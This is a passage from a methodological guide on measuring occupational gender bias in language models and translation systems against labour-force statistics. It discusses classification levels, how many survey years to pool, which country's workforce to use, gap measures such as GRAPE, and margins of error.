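Weighting also means that small unit groups have little effect on the overall rate. If the model never made anyone in unit group B a woman, its weighted rate would fall only from 83% to 81%. The tester should therefore also publish the unweighted outputs for each unit group, even without a reference to compare them with.

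#### Testing only homogeneous groups

Another option is to keep only minor groups in which the mismatch can't create a large false gap. These include groups with a single unit group, such as 412 for general secretaries, and groups whose unit groups have similar shares of women in a national source. If those shares are all within 10 percentage points of each other, the false gap can't exceed 10 points, however the texts are distributed across them.

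Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues used a similar filter when they compared model outputs with people's stereotypes. They dropped minor groups whose unit groups had very different stereotype ratings, which left 59 minor groups. When the reference is labour force data, the filter should instead use the share of women in each unit group, because occupations with similar stereotype ratings can still have different shares of women.

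This method requires no weights, but the test then excludes occupation groups that combine male-dominated and female-dominated work, where a model's stereotypes may be easiest to see.

#### Reporting bounds

Without reliable employment figures for the unit groups, the tester can still check whether any set of weights would explain the gap. In the example, the model's outputs are 90% and 20% feminine, so its weighted rate must be between 20% and 90%. The reference of 83% is within this range, so the model could match the workforce and the tester can't claim bias. If the outputs were 60% and 20% feminine, no weighting could produce 83%, so the model would be producing too few feminine outputs.

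If the tester knows the numbers of workers but not their sex, it is also possible to limit the real women's share of each unit group. For a minor group with women's share P and a unit group with a proportion s of its workers, the limits are:

lowest possible share = (P − (1 − s)) / s, or 0 if this is negative

highest possible share = P / s, or 100% if this is larger

Unit group A has 90% of the workers, so its women's share must be between 81.1% and 92.2%. If 60% of a model's output for A were feminine, that share would be too low. For unit group B, the limits are 0% and 100%, so the three-digit reference provides no information about it. In general, bounds are useful for a unit group that contains most of its minor group's workers, but not for a small one.

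### Choosing the level

For most tests with the EU-LFS, the three-digit level is the best starting point, because broader levels would discard differences that bias tests are meant to examine. The tester can then decide on each occupation as follows:

1. Assign four-digit codes to the titles whenever the wording allows, because it is easy to shorten a code later but not to lengthen it.
2. Use the minor group's women's share as the reference if its effective sample is at least about 100.
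3. If the sample is too small, pool several years of data or merge the minor group with a similar one in the same sub-major group.
4. If coders can't agree on a minor group for a title, compare the model with each plausible group, or replace the title.
5. If the minor group contains several unit groups, weight the outputs by employment. Without usable weights, keep the group only if it is homogeneous, or report bounds.

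A four-digit national reference is better when it meets the same sample requirement and covers the right country. A British test could use SOC 2020 codes for large occupations and merge the small ones. References in the same test can differ in level of detail, as long as each worker counts towards only one of them and the tester sets the rules before seeing the outputs.

The tester should then repeat the analysis one level up, weighting both the reference and the outputs by employment. Suppose a country has 40,000 doctors, 45% of them women, and 60,000 nurses, 90% of them women. A model makes 5% of the doctors and all of the nurses women:

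| Group | Women's share | Model's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 45% | 5% | −40 points |
| Nurses | 90% | 100% | +10 points |
| Both, combined | 72% | 62% | −10 points |

A smaller gap is normal at a broader level because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, so the smaller gap for the combined group doesn't contradict the detailed results. If changing the level reverses the overall direction of the bias or the ranking of two models, the conclusion depends on the level of detail. The tester should then find the occupations that cause the change, check their codes and weights, and report the results at both levels.

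## Choosing the years and the country

Pooling several years of survey data gives a tester more respondents in each occupation, so the estimate of the women's share is less noisy. But the estimate is then an average over those years and may be out of date. If the share has been rising steadily, a thirteen-year average gives the share six years before the end of the period. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* uses US averages for 2025 alone, while the study of translation into French and Greek used data from 2011 to 2023.

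### How many years to pool

The mean squared error of an estimate is the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value, so a lower figure is better. If a tester uses the average of k years to estimate the women's share in the last of them, it is approximately:

mean squared error = d²((k − 1)/2)² + σ²/k

Here d is the yearly change in the women's share and σ is the standard error of one year's estimate, both in percentage points. The first term is the error from using old data. A three-year average is centred one year before the latest year, and a thirteen-year average six years before, so if the share changes by 1 point a year, the averages are out of date by 1 and 6 points. The second term is sampling error, which shrinks as the tester adds years.

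The table uses the earlier example of an occupation with 62% women and an effective sample of 160, for which σ is 3.84 points.

| Years pooled | Error if the share changes by 0.2 points a year | By 0.5 points | By 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| 9 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 17.6 |
| 13 | 2.6 | 10.1 | 37.1 |

With a change of 1 point a year, three years of data are best, and thirteen are much worse than one. With a change of 0.2 points a year, thirteen years are better than three, and nine are slightly better than thirteen. The square root of each figure is the typical error in percentage points, so a figure of 37.1 corresponds to a reference that is usually about 6 points off. Larger occupations need fewer years. For example, two years give the lowest error when the standard error is 1 point and the change is 1 point a year.

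The margin of error doesn't account for how old the data are. In this example, a thirteen-year average has a 95% interval of about 2 points either way, but the share changes by 1 point a year, so the average is 6 points behind the current share. The current share would probably lie outside the interval, and a model that matched today's workforce would appear biased.

The formula assumes that the share changes by the same amount every year, that every year has the same standard error and that the yearly samples are independent. The samples are not fully independent, because countries interview some people in two consecutive years. Since 2021, EU rules have required the samples for the same quarter of consecutive years to overlap by at least 20%, according to Eurostat. If neighbouring years' estimates had a correlation of 0.2 and the share changed by 1 point a year, the error of a three-year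 average would be 7.2 instead of 5.9, which is still half the error of a single year.

#### Trends and weights

Instead of averaging, the tester can fit a straight line to all the years and use its value for the last one. This removes the lag but adds error from estimating the slope. With thirteen years, the error is 4.1 however fast the share changes. That is smaller than the error of a three-year average when the share changes by 1 point a year, but larger than that of a thirteen-year average when it changes by 0.2 points a year. With three years, the error is 12.3, hardly better than using a single year. A line is also a poor choice if the share has recently levelled off, because the fitted values will keep rising.

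The tester can compromise by giving recent years more weight. With weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for five years, starting with the latest, the error is 5.4 when the trend is 1 point a year, lower than with a simple average of three or five years. When the trend is 0.2 points a year, the error is 3.7, slightly higher than the 3.1 for five equally weighted years.

To choose between these methods, the tester needs a rough idea of how fast the share is changing. In the example, a line fitted to thirteen years of data estimates the yearly change to within about 0.6 points. Two consecutive years are not enough, because the difference between them has a standard error of 5.4 points, several times any plausible yearly change.

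Estimates for broader occupational groups are less noisy. EIGE's *Share of women and men employed in occupations* provides a free series for education, health and welfare occupations, based on the EU-LFS and starting in 2011. Its two-digit groups combine nurses and doctors, so a trend among nurses could hide a different one among doctors.

### How fast the share of women doctors has changed

The figures for doctors show how large the yearly change can be. They come from GOSt-MT (Menis Mastromichalakis et al., 2025), a knowledge graph, or database of linked entries, that combines labour statistics with counts of how often texts present each occupation as male or female.

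| Country | Earlier women's share | Latest women's share | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 39.4% (2011) | 47.5% (2021) | 0.8 points |
| UK | 44.6% (2011) | 49.4% (2023) | 0.4 points |
| Greece | 36.1% (lowest in 2011–2022) | 43.5% (2022) | Depends on the year of the low |

A thirteen-year average would be about 5 points behind the latest year at the French pace and 2.4 points behind at the UK pace. For an occupation with the standard error in the earlier example, the best averaging period under the formula is four years at the French pace and six at the UK pace. Three to five years is therefore a sensible default for occupations of that size. A tester can use a longer period for small occupations.

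The text of the GOSt-MT paper also gives Greek percentages for 2023, 57.53% men and 43.47% women, which add up to 101%. Elsewhere the paper gives 56.53% men for 2022, the last year of its Greek data, so 2023 and 57.53% are probably both mistakes.

The three series come from different kinds of sources. Eurostat does not publish a separate figure for French doctors, so Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues took theirs from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the World Health Organization. For the UK, they generally used Eurostat data up to 2019 and national data, which use a different classification, from 2020. That switch could explain part of the UK change.

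### Breaks in the series

A change in the survey can look like a change in the workforce. Two such breaks affect every country in the EU-LFS.

In 2011 the survey moved from ISCO-88 to ISCO-08. An occupational group can have a similar name in both classifications but contain different jobs, so its share of women can jump without anyone changing occupation. The researchers' files have separate variables for the two classifications, one ending in 2010 and the other starting in 2011. A pool of years should therefore start no earlier than 2011, which allows at most thirteen years for a release that ends in 2023.

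In 2021 a new legal basis changed who counts as employed, including the treatment of some people on parental leave. Eurostat converted older records to the new variables as far as possible, but kept the old employment status for years up to 2020. It marks a break in every series in 2021 and doesn't correct its detailed results for the break.

The data for one occupation are usually too noisy to show whether the new definition changed the share of women in it, but a tester can average the changes across all occupations. Suppose the share normally rises by an average of 0.2 percentage points a year but falls by an average of 2 points between 2020 and 2021. If the change for each of 100 occupations has an independent standard error of 5.4 points, the average has a standard error of only about 0.5 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. It could still be due to the pandemic rather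 than the new definition.

The easiest way to avoid the problem is to start in 2021. That provides three years of data in the release ending in 2023 and five in one ending in 2025, which is about as many as the formula gives for an occupation changing at the pace seen in France.

Eurostat also lists smaller breaks, such as changes to national questionnaires and new population totals after a census. New totals alter the survey weights but should have little effect on women's share of an occupation unless they change the balance between women and men.

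The last complete year of UK data in the EU-LFS is 2019. A tester could compare France, Greece and the UK on the same basis by using 2017 to 2019 for all three, but the reference would then be at least seven years old. National figures for the UK are newer, but they use a different occupational classification.

#### The next version of ISCO

The next change of classification is some years away. The ILO worked on the structure of a revised ISCO during 2025, planned to do more in 2026 and 2027, and intends to present the result to the International Conference of Labour Statisticians in 2028, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee of Experts on International Statistical Classifications* (2025).

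The EU-LFS began using ISCO-08 a little over three years after experts adopted it. A similar delay after 2028 would put the first EU-LFS data under the new classification in the early 2030s. Testers should keep using ISCO-08 until then.

### Which period the reference should describe

The formula treats the latest year as the target. This suits a test of whether a model's outputs fit the present workforce. The present workforce should be the default for undated sentences, because most people who write "The doctor arrived late" in a message mean a doctor working now.

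Even the latest survey data are slightly out of date. If the share of women among French doctors kept rising by 0.8 percentage points a year, a reference for 2023 would be 2.4 points too low in 2026. The tester could add the expected change to the reference, but only if the trend is well established. Otherwise it is better to state the survey year and treat small gaps between the model and the workforce with caution.

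#### The period of the training data

A tester who wants to explain a model's behaviour may prefer survey data from the same years as the model's training texts. If the model's output matches the workforce of 2010 but includes too few women for 2026, the tester has reason to suspect that old texts are the cause.

This works best when the texts have known dates. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) compared census figures by decade with embeddings of single words, and found that embeddings can reliably capture the stereotypes of a particular time. But one set of embeddings came from Google News articles from several years, and the study acknowledges that occupation figures for 2015 did not exactly match them.

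Language models learn from an even wider mixture, and the date their training data end is a poor guide to the data's average age. *Set the Clock* (2024) used 20,000 questions whose answers change over time, with the answers for each year from 2000 to 2023. Models such as LLaMa2, whose training data ran to 2022, mostly gave answers from earlier years, such as 2019. Further training could shift the models towards a chosen year. The questions were factual, and a model's associations between gender and occupation could be older or newer than its facts. The models are also old now, but the result is a good reason not to assume that the reference year should be the year the training data end.

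Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues counted lawyers in WMT, a collection of texts widely used to train translation systems. When a text gave a lawyer's gender, it was male in more than 85% of cases. In their labour statistics, women were between 56% and 62% of lawyers in every year from 2011 to 2022, so no choice of years within that period would make the texts match the workforce. The gap could come from much older texts, or from the kinds of lawyer that people write about.

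If the training data are public, counting the genders in them is better than guessing which years of labour statistics might represent them. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* did this for part of the training data of OLMo 3, an open language model. In about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses, most of the 15 occupations it tested were mainly male. A tester can use such a count alongside the labour statistics to see where a gap between the model and the workforce first appears.

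#### The period a text describes

If the aim is historical accuracy, a story set in 1950 should be compared with reference data from 1950. The EU-LFS files start in 1983, so older censuses are a better source, although their occupational categories may be hard to match.

For earlier centuries there may be no statistics. *Synthetic History* (2025) tested image generators on scenes from the 17th to the 21st century and used estimates from GPT-4o, a language model, as the reference. One generator, FLUX.1, showed more men in scenes of cooking and dining than GPT-4o estimated, which was mostly women until the 20th century. It also showed more women than estimated in scenes of education from the 17th and 18th centuries. These comparisons are useful for finding cases to investigate, but a language model's estimates may contain the same stereotypes that the test is meant to detect, so a tester should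 not give them the same weight as survey results.

### Which country's workforce

Greece is the obvious main reference for Greek, since most Greek speakers live there. Cyprus, which is also in the EU-LFS, can serve as a check. English and French are harder, because people speak them in many countries with different workforces. Touileb and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study and propose comparing models with occupation lists from several countries.

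Their results also show how easily a tester can misread such a comparison. They scored the same English models against UK and US statistics:

| Model | Descriptive score, UK | Descriptive score, US | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 35.33 | 43.29 | 7.96 |
| BERT large | 40.43 | 48.88 | 8.45 |
| RoBERTa base | 34.56 | 42.81 | 8.25 |
| RoBERTa large | 34.56 | 42.81 | 8.25 |

The higher scores on the US list do not necessarily mean that the models reflect the American workforce better than the British one. The RoBERTa models appear to associate almost every occupation with women, so they would score higher simply because a larger proportion of the occupations on the US list are mostly female. The BERT scores rose by about the same amount, so the difference between the lists could explain most of their improvement too. The US list also has only 314 occupations, less than a tenth as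 many as the UK list. A fair comparison between countries requires the same occupations in each.

Farkas and Németh's Hungarian reference, the census, covered 485 occupational categories, but they could use only 239 from their US reference, partly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not report the gender split for categories with fewer than 50,000 workers. The error rates they reported for the two countries therefore apply to different sets of occupations. Both references were also nine years older than the translations, which dated from April 2020.

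#### The source country or the target country

A translation test can use workforce statistics from a country where people speak either the source language or the target language. Farkas and Németh considered Google Translate's training data. The early texts came from the United Nations and the European Parliament and were probably mostly in English, which is a reason to use US statistics. From 2014 Google Translate was also trained on its users' data, which makes Hungarian statistics relevant too.

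That argument is about explaining the system's behaviour. For testing whether translations fit the real workforce, the country where the workers live matters more than the language of either text. A Hungarian letter about a doctor probably concerns a doctor in Hungary, even in English translation. An English sentence could be about a doctor almost anywhere, including Greece if a Greek company wrote it for foreign customers. Using the target country for translation from English is therefore a convention that the tester should state. The source countries are a reasonable second comparison.

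#### One country, a mix or a range

Suppose a company tests an English-language assistant with 60% of its users in the UK, 30% in France and 10% in Greece. It can compare the gender split of doctors in the assistant's stories with the split in one country, an average weighted by users, or the range across all three countries. The table uses the GOSt-MT shares and ignores sampling error.

| Reference | Women's share of doctors | If 46% of the model's doctors are women | If 5% are women |
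|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 43.5% | 2.5 points too many | 38.5 points too few |
| France | 47.5% | 1.5 points too few | 42.5 points too few |
| UK | 49.4% | 3.4 points too few | 44.4 points too few |
| Weighted mix | 48.3% | 2.3 points too few | 43.3 points too few |
| Range | 43.5% to 49.4% | Within the range | 38.5 to 44.4 points too few |

The choice of country changes the direction of the result for the first model but hardly affects the second. Part of the difference between countries arises because the French figure is for 2021 and the UK figure is for 2023. If the French share kept rising at its earlier pace, it would have reached 49.1% by 2023, almost the same as in the UK. The tester should compare figures for the same year before attributing a difference to the countries.

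A single country is the best reference when the company sells the system in one market or the test sentences mention a place. It is also the easiest to explain. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) used Finnish statistics to sort occupations into five groups by women's share, and notes that some occupations could belong to a different group in another country. For example, an occupation with 92% women in Finland and 88% in another country would drop out of the top group there, because that group starts at 90%.

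A mix is useful when the tester needs one number for a language that people speak in several countries:

mixed reference = Σ (country's weight × women's share in that country)

The weight given to each country should depend on the purpose of the test. Weighting by number of users suits a test of what people see, and weighting by the amount of text from each country suits an attempt to explain what the model learned. Numbers of speakers are easier to find, but they include many people who never use the system. Pooling the survey records would weight each country by its number of doctors, which is seldom what the tester intends.

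A reference that combines countries can also fail to match any of them. If women were 20% of an occupation in one country and 80% in another of equal weight, the reference would be 50%. A model whose output was half women would match the reference exactly but be off by 30 percentage points in each country.

Using the range of national shares avoids having to choose weights, and a finding that holds in every country is hard to dispute. However, adding countries can make bias harder to detect. If the share of women is 20% in one country and 80% in another, a model could produce any proportion between them and remain within the range. The tester should include only countries where the system has a substantial number of users, and list them before running the test.

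For most tests, the country with the most users should be the main reference, with the range across countries as a check. A test of French could use France and add Belgium, Luxembourg and Switzerland from the EU-LFS, although the national figures for these countries also cover people who speak other languages. French-speaking countries in Africa require other surveys, and leaving them out limits the conclusion to Europe. For English after 2020, Ireland is the only mainly English-speaking country with three-digit codes in the EU-LFS files, so the tester will need national statistics for the UK and the US.

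The tester can also name a country in the prompt and compare the outputs with that country's workforce. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* found that models followed national gender patterns when asked about them, but produced too many men when they generated media in local languages. A good match for "a doctor in Kenya" in an English prompt therefore doesn't show that the model will match the Kenyan workforce when prompted in Swahili, which is a reason to test the two separately.

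## Measuring the gap between a model and the reference

With a labour reference in place, the tester has two percentages for each occupation: the women's share of the workers and the feminine share of the model's outputs. Several measures can express the distance between them, and they can disagree about which occupation is worst. The examples below use these invented figures:

| Occupation | Workers | Women's share | Feminine outputs |
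|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 50,000 | 4% | 1% |
| Doctors | 50,000 | 40% | 10% |
| Teachers | 100,000 | 70% | 60% |
| Secretaries | 300,000 | 90% | 99% |

### Four measures

Three of the measures describe one occupation at a time. If p is the model's rate for one gender and p_ref is the reference rate for the same gender, they are:

difference = p − p_ref

GRAPE = (p − p_ref) / p_ref

log odds ratio = ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln[p_ref / (1 − p_ref)]

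Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues introduced GRAPE, which is the difference between the model's rate for a gender and the reference rate, divided by the reference rate. It is 0 if the model matches the reference, 1 if the model produces that gender twice as often as the reference, and −1 if the model never produces it. The log odds ratio compares the model's odds with the reference odds. Odds are the chance of one outcome divided by the chance of the other, so a 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1.

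| Occupation | Difference, feminine | GRAPE, feminine | GRAPE, masculine | Log odds ratio, feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | −3 points | −0.75 | +0.03 | −1.42 |
| Doctors | −30 points | −0.75 | +0.50 | −1.79 |
| Teachers | −10 points | −0.14 | +0.33 | −0.44 |
| Secretaries | +9 points | +0.10 | −0.90 | +2.40 |

The fourth measure, the correlation between the women's shares and the feminine outputs, describes all the occupations together. For these four it is 0.94.

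Doctors are the worst case by the difference, while secretaries are the worst by masculine GRAPE and the log odds ratio. Electricians and doctors have the same feminine GRAPE score because the model leaves out three quarters of the women in both. This score is useful for electricians, whose gap of 3 points looks trivial, but a ratio doesn't show how many outputs are affected. *What's the Risk*, a guide to medical statistics, illustrates this by comparing risks of 0.2% and 0.1% with risks of 90% and 45%. Both pairs have a ratio of 2, but the differences are 0.1 and 45 points.

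The log odds ratio is symmetric, so the masculine figure is the feminine one with the sign reversed, but it becomes infinite when all of a model's outputs have the same gender. This happens often in translation. The systems that Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues tested used a single gender for an average of 293 of the 436 unit groups. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each count, but the result then depends on the number of texts. If none of the outputs for doctors were feminine, the log odds ratio would be −3.4 with 22 texts and −5.6 with 200.

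Odds ratios are more useful for comparing versions of a model across many occupations. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* estimated that the odds of a female character were 3.14 times as high after OLMo 3's last training stage as they were before any of the later training. An increase of that size would take an occupation from 50% female characters to 76%, or from 5% to 14%.

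### How GRAPE behaves

GRAPE can't fall below −1, but its upper limit, 1/p_ref − 1, rises as the reference share falls. The limit is 1 for a reference share of 50%, 9 for 10% and 49 for 2%. Large positive scores are therefore possible only for a gender that is rare in the occupation.

French administrative and specialised secretaries (minor group 334) show the effect. More than 90% of them were women in 2023, but most of the systems that Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues tested translated them as masculine more than 80% of the time. Rounding to 90% and 80% gives:

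masculine GRAPE = (0.8 − 0.1) / 0.1 = +7.0

feminine GRAPE = (0.2 − 0.9) / 0.9 = −0.78

The two scores describe the same translations. The first means the systems produced masculine forms eight times (not seven) as often as expected from the workforce data, and the second means they produced 78% fewer feminine forms than expected. The difference is 70 percentage points for both forms.

The masculine score is also much more sensitive to errors in the reference. Suppose the 10% share of men comes from an effective sample of 100, which gives a 95% interval of 5.5% to 17.4%. Across that interval, the masculine score ranges from 3.6 to 13.5, while the feminine score stays between −0.79 and −0.76.

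Ranking occupations by GRAPE can also be misleading. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, the highest masculine score for translation from Basque into Spanish was 23.4, for housekeepers, 96.5% of whom are women. Tailors, 92.7% of whom are women, scored 12.4. The scores imply that about 85% of the translations for housekeepers and about 98% of those for tailors were masculine. The gap between the masculine share of translations and men's share of the occupation was therefore about 82 percentage points for housekeepers and 91 for tailors, although the tailors' score was about half as high.

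Medical researchers know this problem from the relative risk, which equals GRAPE plus 1. In *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026) describe a diagnostic model that detects 75% of cases in one group of patients and 90% in another. The ratio of detected cases is 0.83, which looks modest, but the ratio of missed cases (25% to 10%) is 2.5. They suggest the odds ratio or the difference as symmetric alternatives.

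For most tests, the best main figure is the difference in percentage points, reported with the two percentages it comes from. For the French secretaries, a tester would report 10% men in the workforce, 80% masculine translations and a gap of 70 points. GRAPE is also useful when the reference share is small but reliable, as it might be for female electricians in a large country. Testers who report GRAPE should give the scores for both genders or, if there is room for only one, the score for the gender with the larger reference share, because that score always lies between −1 and +1.

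### What correlations and averages hide

A correlation measures whether a model's outputs rise and fall with women's share of each occupation, not whether they are at the right level. Suppose women make up 40%, 60%, 75% and 95% of four occupations, and the model's outputs are 10%, 30%, 45% and 65% feminine. The correlation is 1, but the model's outputs are 30 percentage points too masculine in every occupation. The Basque study found a weaker version of this pattern. Some systems had moderate correlations, but all of them favoured masculine forms.

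The line that best fits the data adds some of the missing information. For the four occupations in the main example, it is:

feminine outputs = −16 + 1.15 × women's share

The slope is above 1, so the model's outputs differ more between occupations than the real shares do. The outputs are also too masculine for an average occupation, since the line predicts 42.5% where the real women's share is 51%.

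An average of the gaps has the opposite weakness, because errors in opposite directions cancel out, as they partly did in the earlier example of doctors and nurses. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, met a similar problem when they tested FitBERT, a model that fills in missing words. They scored how far it exaggerated the link between occupations and pronouns, using the same outputs with four references:

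| Reference | Score for exaggeration |
|---|---|
| "He" and "she" equally often | 0.137 |
| "He", "she" and "they" equally often | 0.091 |
| Counts from English Wikipedia | 0.037 |
| US labour statistics for 2016 | −0.125 |

The negative score means that, overall, the model did not exaggerate the imbalances in the US workforce. But it used "he" too often, which enlarged the imbalance in some occupations and reduced it in others. Wang and Russakovsky explain that these two effects roughly cancelled out in the total.

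The average absolute gap ignores the signs, so positive and negative gaps don't cancel out. In the main example, the average gap is −8.5 points and the average absolute gap is 13 points. However, random error inflates the average absolute gap. If each gap had a standard error of 6 points, a model that matched the workforce perfectly would still show an average absolute gap of about 5 points. The tester should therefore report both averages and calculate how large the absolute one would be from random error alone.

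### The majority-choice problem

The system that guesses individual genders best is more one-sided than the workforce, as the earlier example of nurses showed. If women make up 70% of an occupation, a translation system that always chooses the feminine produces 100% feminine forms, a gap of 30 points, without having learned anything false about the workforce.

*Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If a system's probabilities are right on average but the input contains no information about the answer, always choosing the most likely category raises that category's share to 100%. If the input reveals the answer, there is no distortion. Between these extremes, the system's average prediction error limits the distortion. Gender-ambiguous inputs are close to the worst case, because testers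 write them to contain no information about gender. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) similarly shows that even the most accurate possible classifier can amplify an imbalance.

Dong and colleagues measured the effect in a commercial file of US voters that predicted race from names and addresses. In North Carolina, the file listed 28.2% fewer African-American voters than had identified themselves as African-American. Errors in the probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of this, and choosing the most likely category for each voter accounted for the other 11.9.

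They also tested a method that assigns labels to all the voters together, so that the totals match the probabilities. It was right for 84.1% of voters, compared with 84.4% for choosing the most likely category and 77.6% for random draws. The method works because names and addresses contain information, so it can give the less common label to the voters for whom it is most plausible. In translation, it would have to pick arbitrarily among sentences that reveal nothing about gender, and would do no better than random draws. A translation system also handles requests one at a time, so it can't easily balance them against each other.

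#### Should a system with one output match the workforce?

Testers have good reasons not to expect an exact match from a translator that gives a single answer. In the example with 70% women, always using the feminine form would give 30% of workers the wrong gender, while choosing at random in proportion to the workforce would give 42% the wrong gender. Users may also want the same sentence to be translated the same way every time.

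The opposing argument is that always choosing the majority gender puts all the errors on the minority. A translator that always chooses the feminine is right about every woman and wrong about every man, so even across millions of translations, men never appear in the occupation. Choosing the feminine at random 70% of the time would be wrong about 30% of the women and 70% of the men, but men would at least appear sometimes.

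A fair test should therefore compare the system with two benchmarks, an exact match and a majority-choice system. In the main example, a majority-choice system would produce 0% feminine outputs for electricians and doctors and 100% for teachers and secretaries. Its average absolute gap would be 21 points, compared with 13 for the model, so the model is closer to the workforce. The majority-choice system's outputs would still have a correlation of 0.89 with the women's shares, which is another reason not to treat a high correlation as evidence of a good match.

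Majority choice can't excuse a system that favours the minority gender in an occupation. For example, the systems mostly chose the masculine for the French secretaries, over 90% of whom are women. The tester should count such occupations separately. Majority choice is also a weaker excuse for a model that writes stories, because the model can't misgender a real person and can vary its characters' genders.

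#### Looking behind the choice

When a tester can see the probability a language model assigns to each possible next word, they can measure how much of the gap comes from the learned probabilities and how much from the way the output word is selected. Suppose women make up 70% of an occupation, the model's average probability of a feminine article is 60%, and 95% of its actual outputs are feminine. The total gap of +25 points consists of −10 points from the probabilities and +35 points from the selection. Adjusting the probabilities in favour of men would then make them less accurate.

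The choice depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely word. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a set of true-or-false questions where the model's probability of answering correctly varies evenly between one third and 1. The average score is 67% at normal temperature and 75% at temperature 0, because temperature 0 rounds each probability to 0 or 1. The Basque study set the temperature to 0 for several models to make the results reproducible, but acknowledges that this doesn't reflect the variation in real use. Testers should use the setting that users will get.

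### The margin of error of the gap

Both the women's share and the model's rate are estimates, so the gap has two sources of error. They are independent, because the survey and the test use separate samples:

standard error of the gap = √(SE_model² + SE_ref²)

95% interval = (p − p_ref) ± 1.96 × standard error of the gap

Suppose the reference is the earlier occupation with 62% women and a standard error of 3.84 points. The tester runs 40 texts five times each, and 80% of the 200 outputs are feminine. Repeated outputs for the same text tend to agree. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, which raises the model's standard error from 2.8 points, the value for 200 independent outputs, to 4.9. Combined with the error in the reference, this gives the 18-point gap a standard error of 6.2 points and a 95% interval of about 6 to 30 points. A tester who ignored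 both the repetition and the error in the reference would report an interval of about 12 to 24 points.

Adding new texts reduces the error more than running the same texts again. In an example of Miller's, running each question twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, but even unlimited repetition reduces it by only two thirds. Doubling the number of questions would halve the variance, and adding more would continue to reduce it toward zero.

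#### Overall scores and clustered outputs

For an overall score, outputs about the same occupation form a cluster, because a model that makes one electrician a man will probably do the same with the next. Miller's formula for the clustered standard error can be written as:

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √[Σ (sum of deviations in each cluster)²]

Here n is the number of outputs. An output's score can be 1 if it is feminine or 0 if it is masculine, minus women's share of the occupation. A deviation is an output's score minus the average score.

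Adjusting for clustering can greatly widen the margin of error. Suppose a test has 100 occupations with 20 outputs each, and the model makes all the workers women in half of the occupations and men in the other half. The overall feminine rate is 50%, with a margin of error of 2.2 points if the tester treats the 2,000 outputs as independent. With clustering, the margin is 9.8 points, because the test has only 100 independent observations. In Miller's data, adjusting for clustering tripled the standard error on one reading test.

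A bootstrap that redraws whole occupations gives a similar result. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that resamples clusters like this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of one question are not independent. It also cites a 2026 finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. To account for error in the reference, the tester can also redraw the survey households in each round.

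Resampling occupations makes sense if the tested occupations are a sample from a longer list. If the test covers every minor group, there are no other occupations to generalise to, and the tester should resample the texts within each group instead.

#### Small numbers of texts

Miller recommends intervals based on the normal distribution for tests with many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that these intervals are unreliable for small tests and that bootstrap intervals also perform poorly. This matters for single occupations, which may have only a few dozen texts. The Wilson interval, recommended earlier for very segregated occupations, still works for samples this small. If all 22 texts about electricians come out masculine, the interval for the feminine rate runs from 0% to 14.9%.

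The tester can combine the Wilson intervals for the model (L to U) and the reference (L_ref to U_ref):

lower limit = gap − √[(p − L)² + (U_ref − p_ref)²]

upper limit = gap + √[(U − p)² + (p_ref − L_ref)²]

For electricians, the survey puts the women's share at 4% with an effective sample of 100, so the gap is −4 points, with an interval from −9.8 to +11.1. Because the interval includes zero, the tester can't claim bias from these 22 texts, even though all of them came out masculine.

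#### Comparing two models

When two models face the same reference, its error cancels out of the difference between their gaps:

(p_A − p_ref) − (p_B − p_ref) = p_A − p_B

A tester can show that one model produces more feminine outputs than another even when the reference is too imprecise to show which is closer to the workforce's gender composition. Testing both models on the same texts makes the comparison more precise. In Miller's example, a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

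Developers who compare training methods face another source of variation. Wang and Russakovsky found that measures of bias can change considerably when developers retrain the same model from a different random starting point, even if its accuracy hardly changes. They recommend calculating confidence intervals over several training runs. Of the 48 fairness papers they surveyed, 25 reported a fairness measure without error bars.

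#### Mistakes in reading the outputs

None of these intervals covers mistakes in labelling the outputs. The OLMo 3 study checked its automatic labels on 9,600 stories for which the prompt had stated the character's gender. The labels were right for 90.5%, gave the other gender for 5.5% and gave no gender for 4.0%. If software swapped 5% of the labels in each direction, a model that made 1% of electricians women would appear to make 5.9% of them women. If the reference were 4%, the model would then appear to produce too many women when it actually produced too few. Testers should check a sample of labels by hand, especially in very segregated occupations.

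### Testing many occupations

A tester who checks 130 minor groups at the 5% level should expect six or seven false alarms even if the model matches the workforce in all of them. Each check produces a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real gap. Two standard corrections start by sorting these p-values from smallest to largest.

Holm's method compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first failure. It limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/m and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. It is designed to limit false alarms to an average of 5% of the accepted results.

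| p-value | Holm's limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
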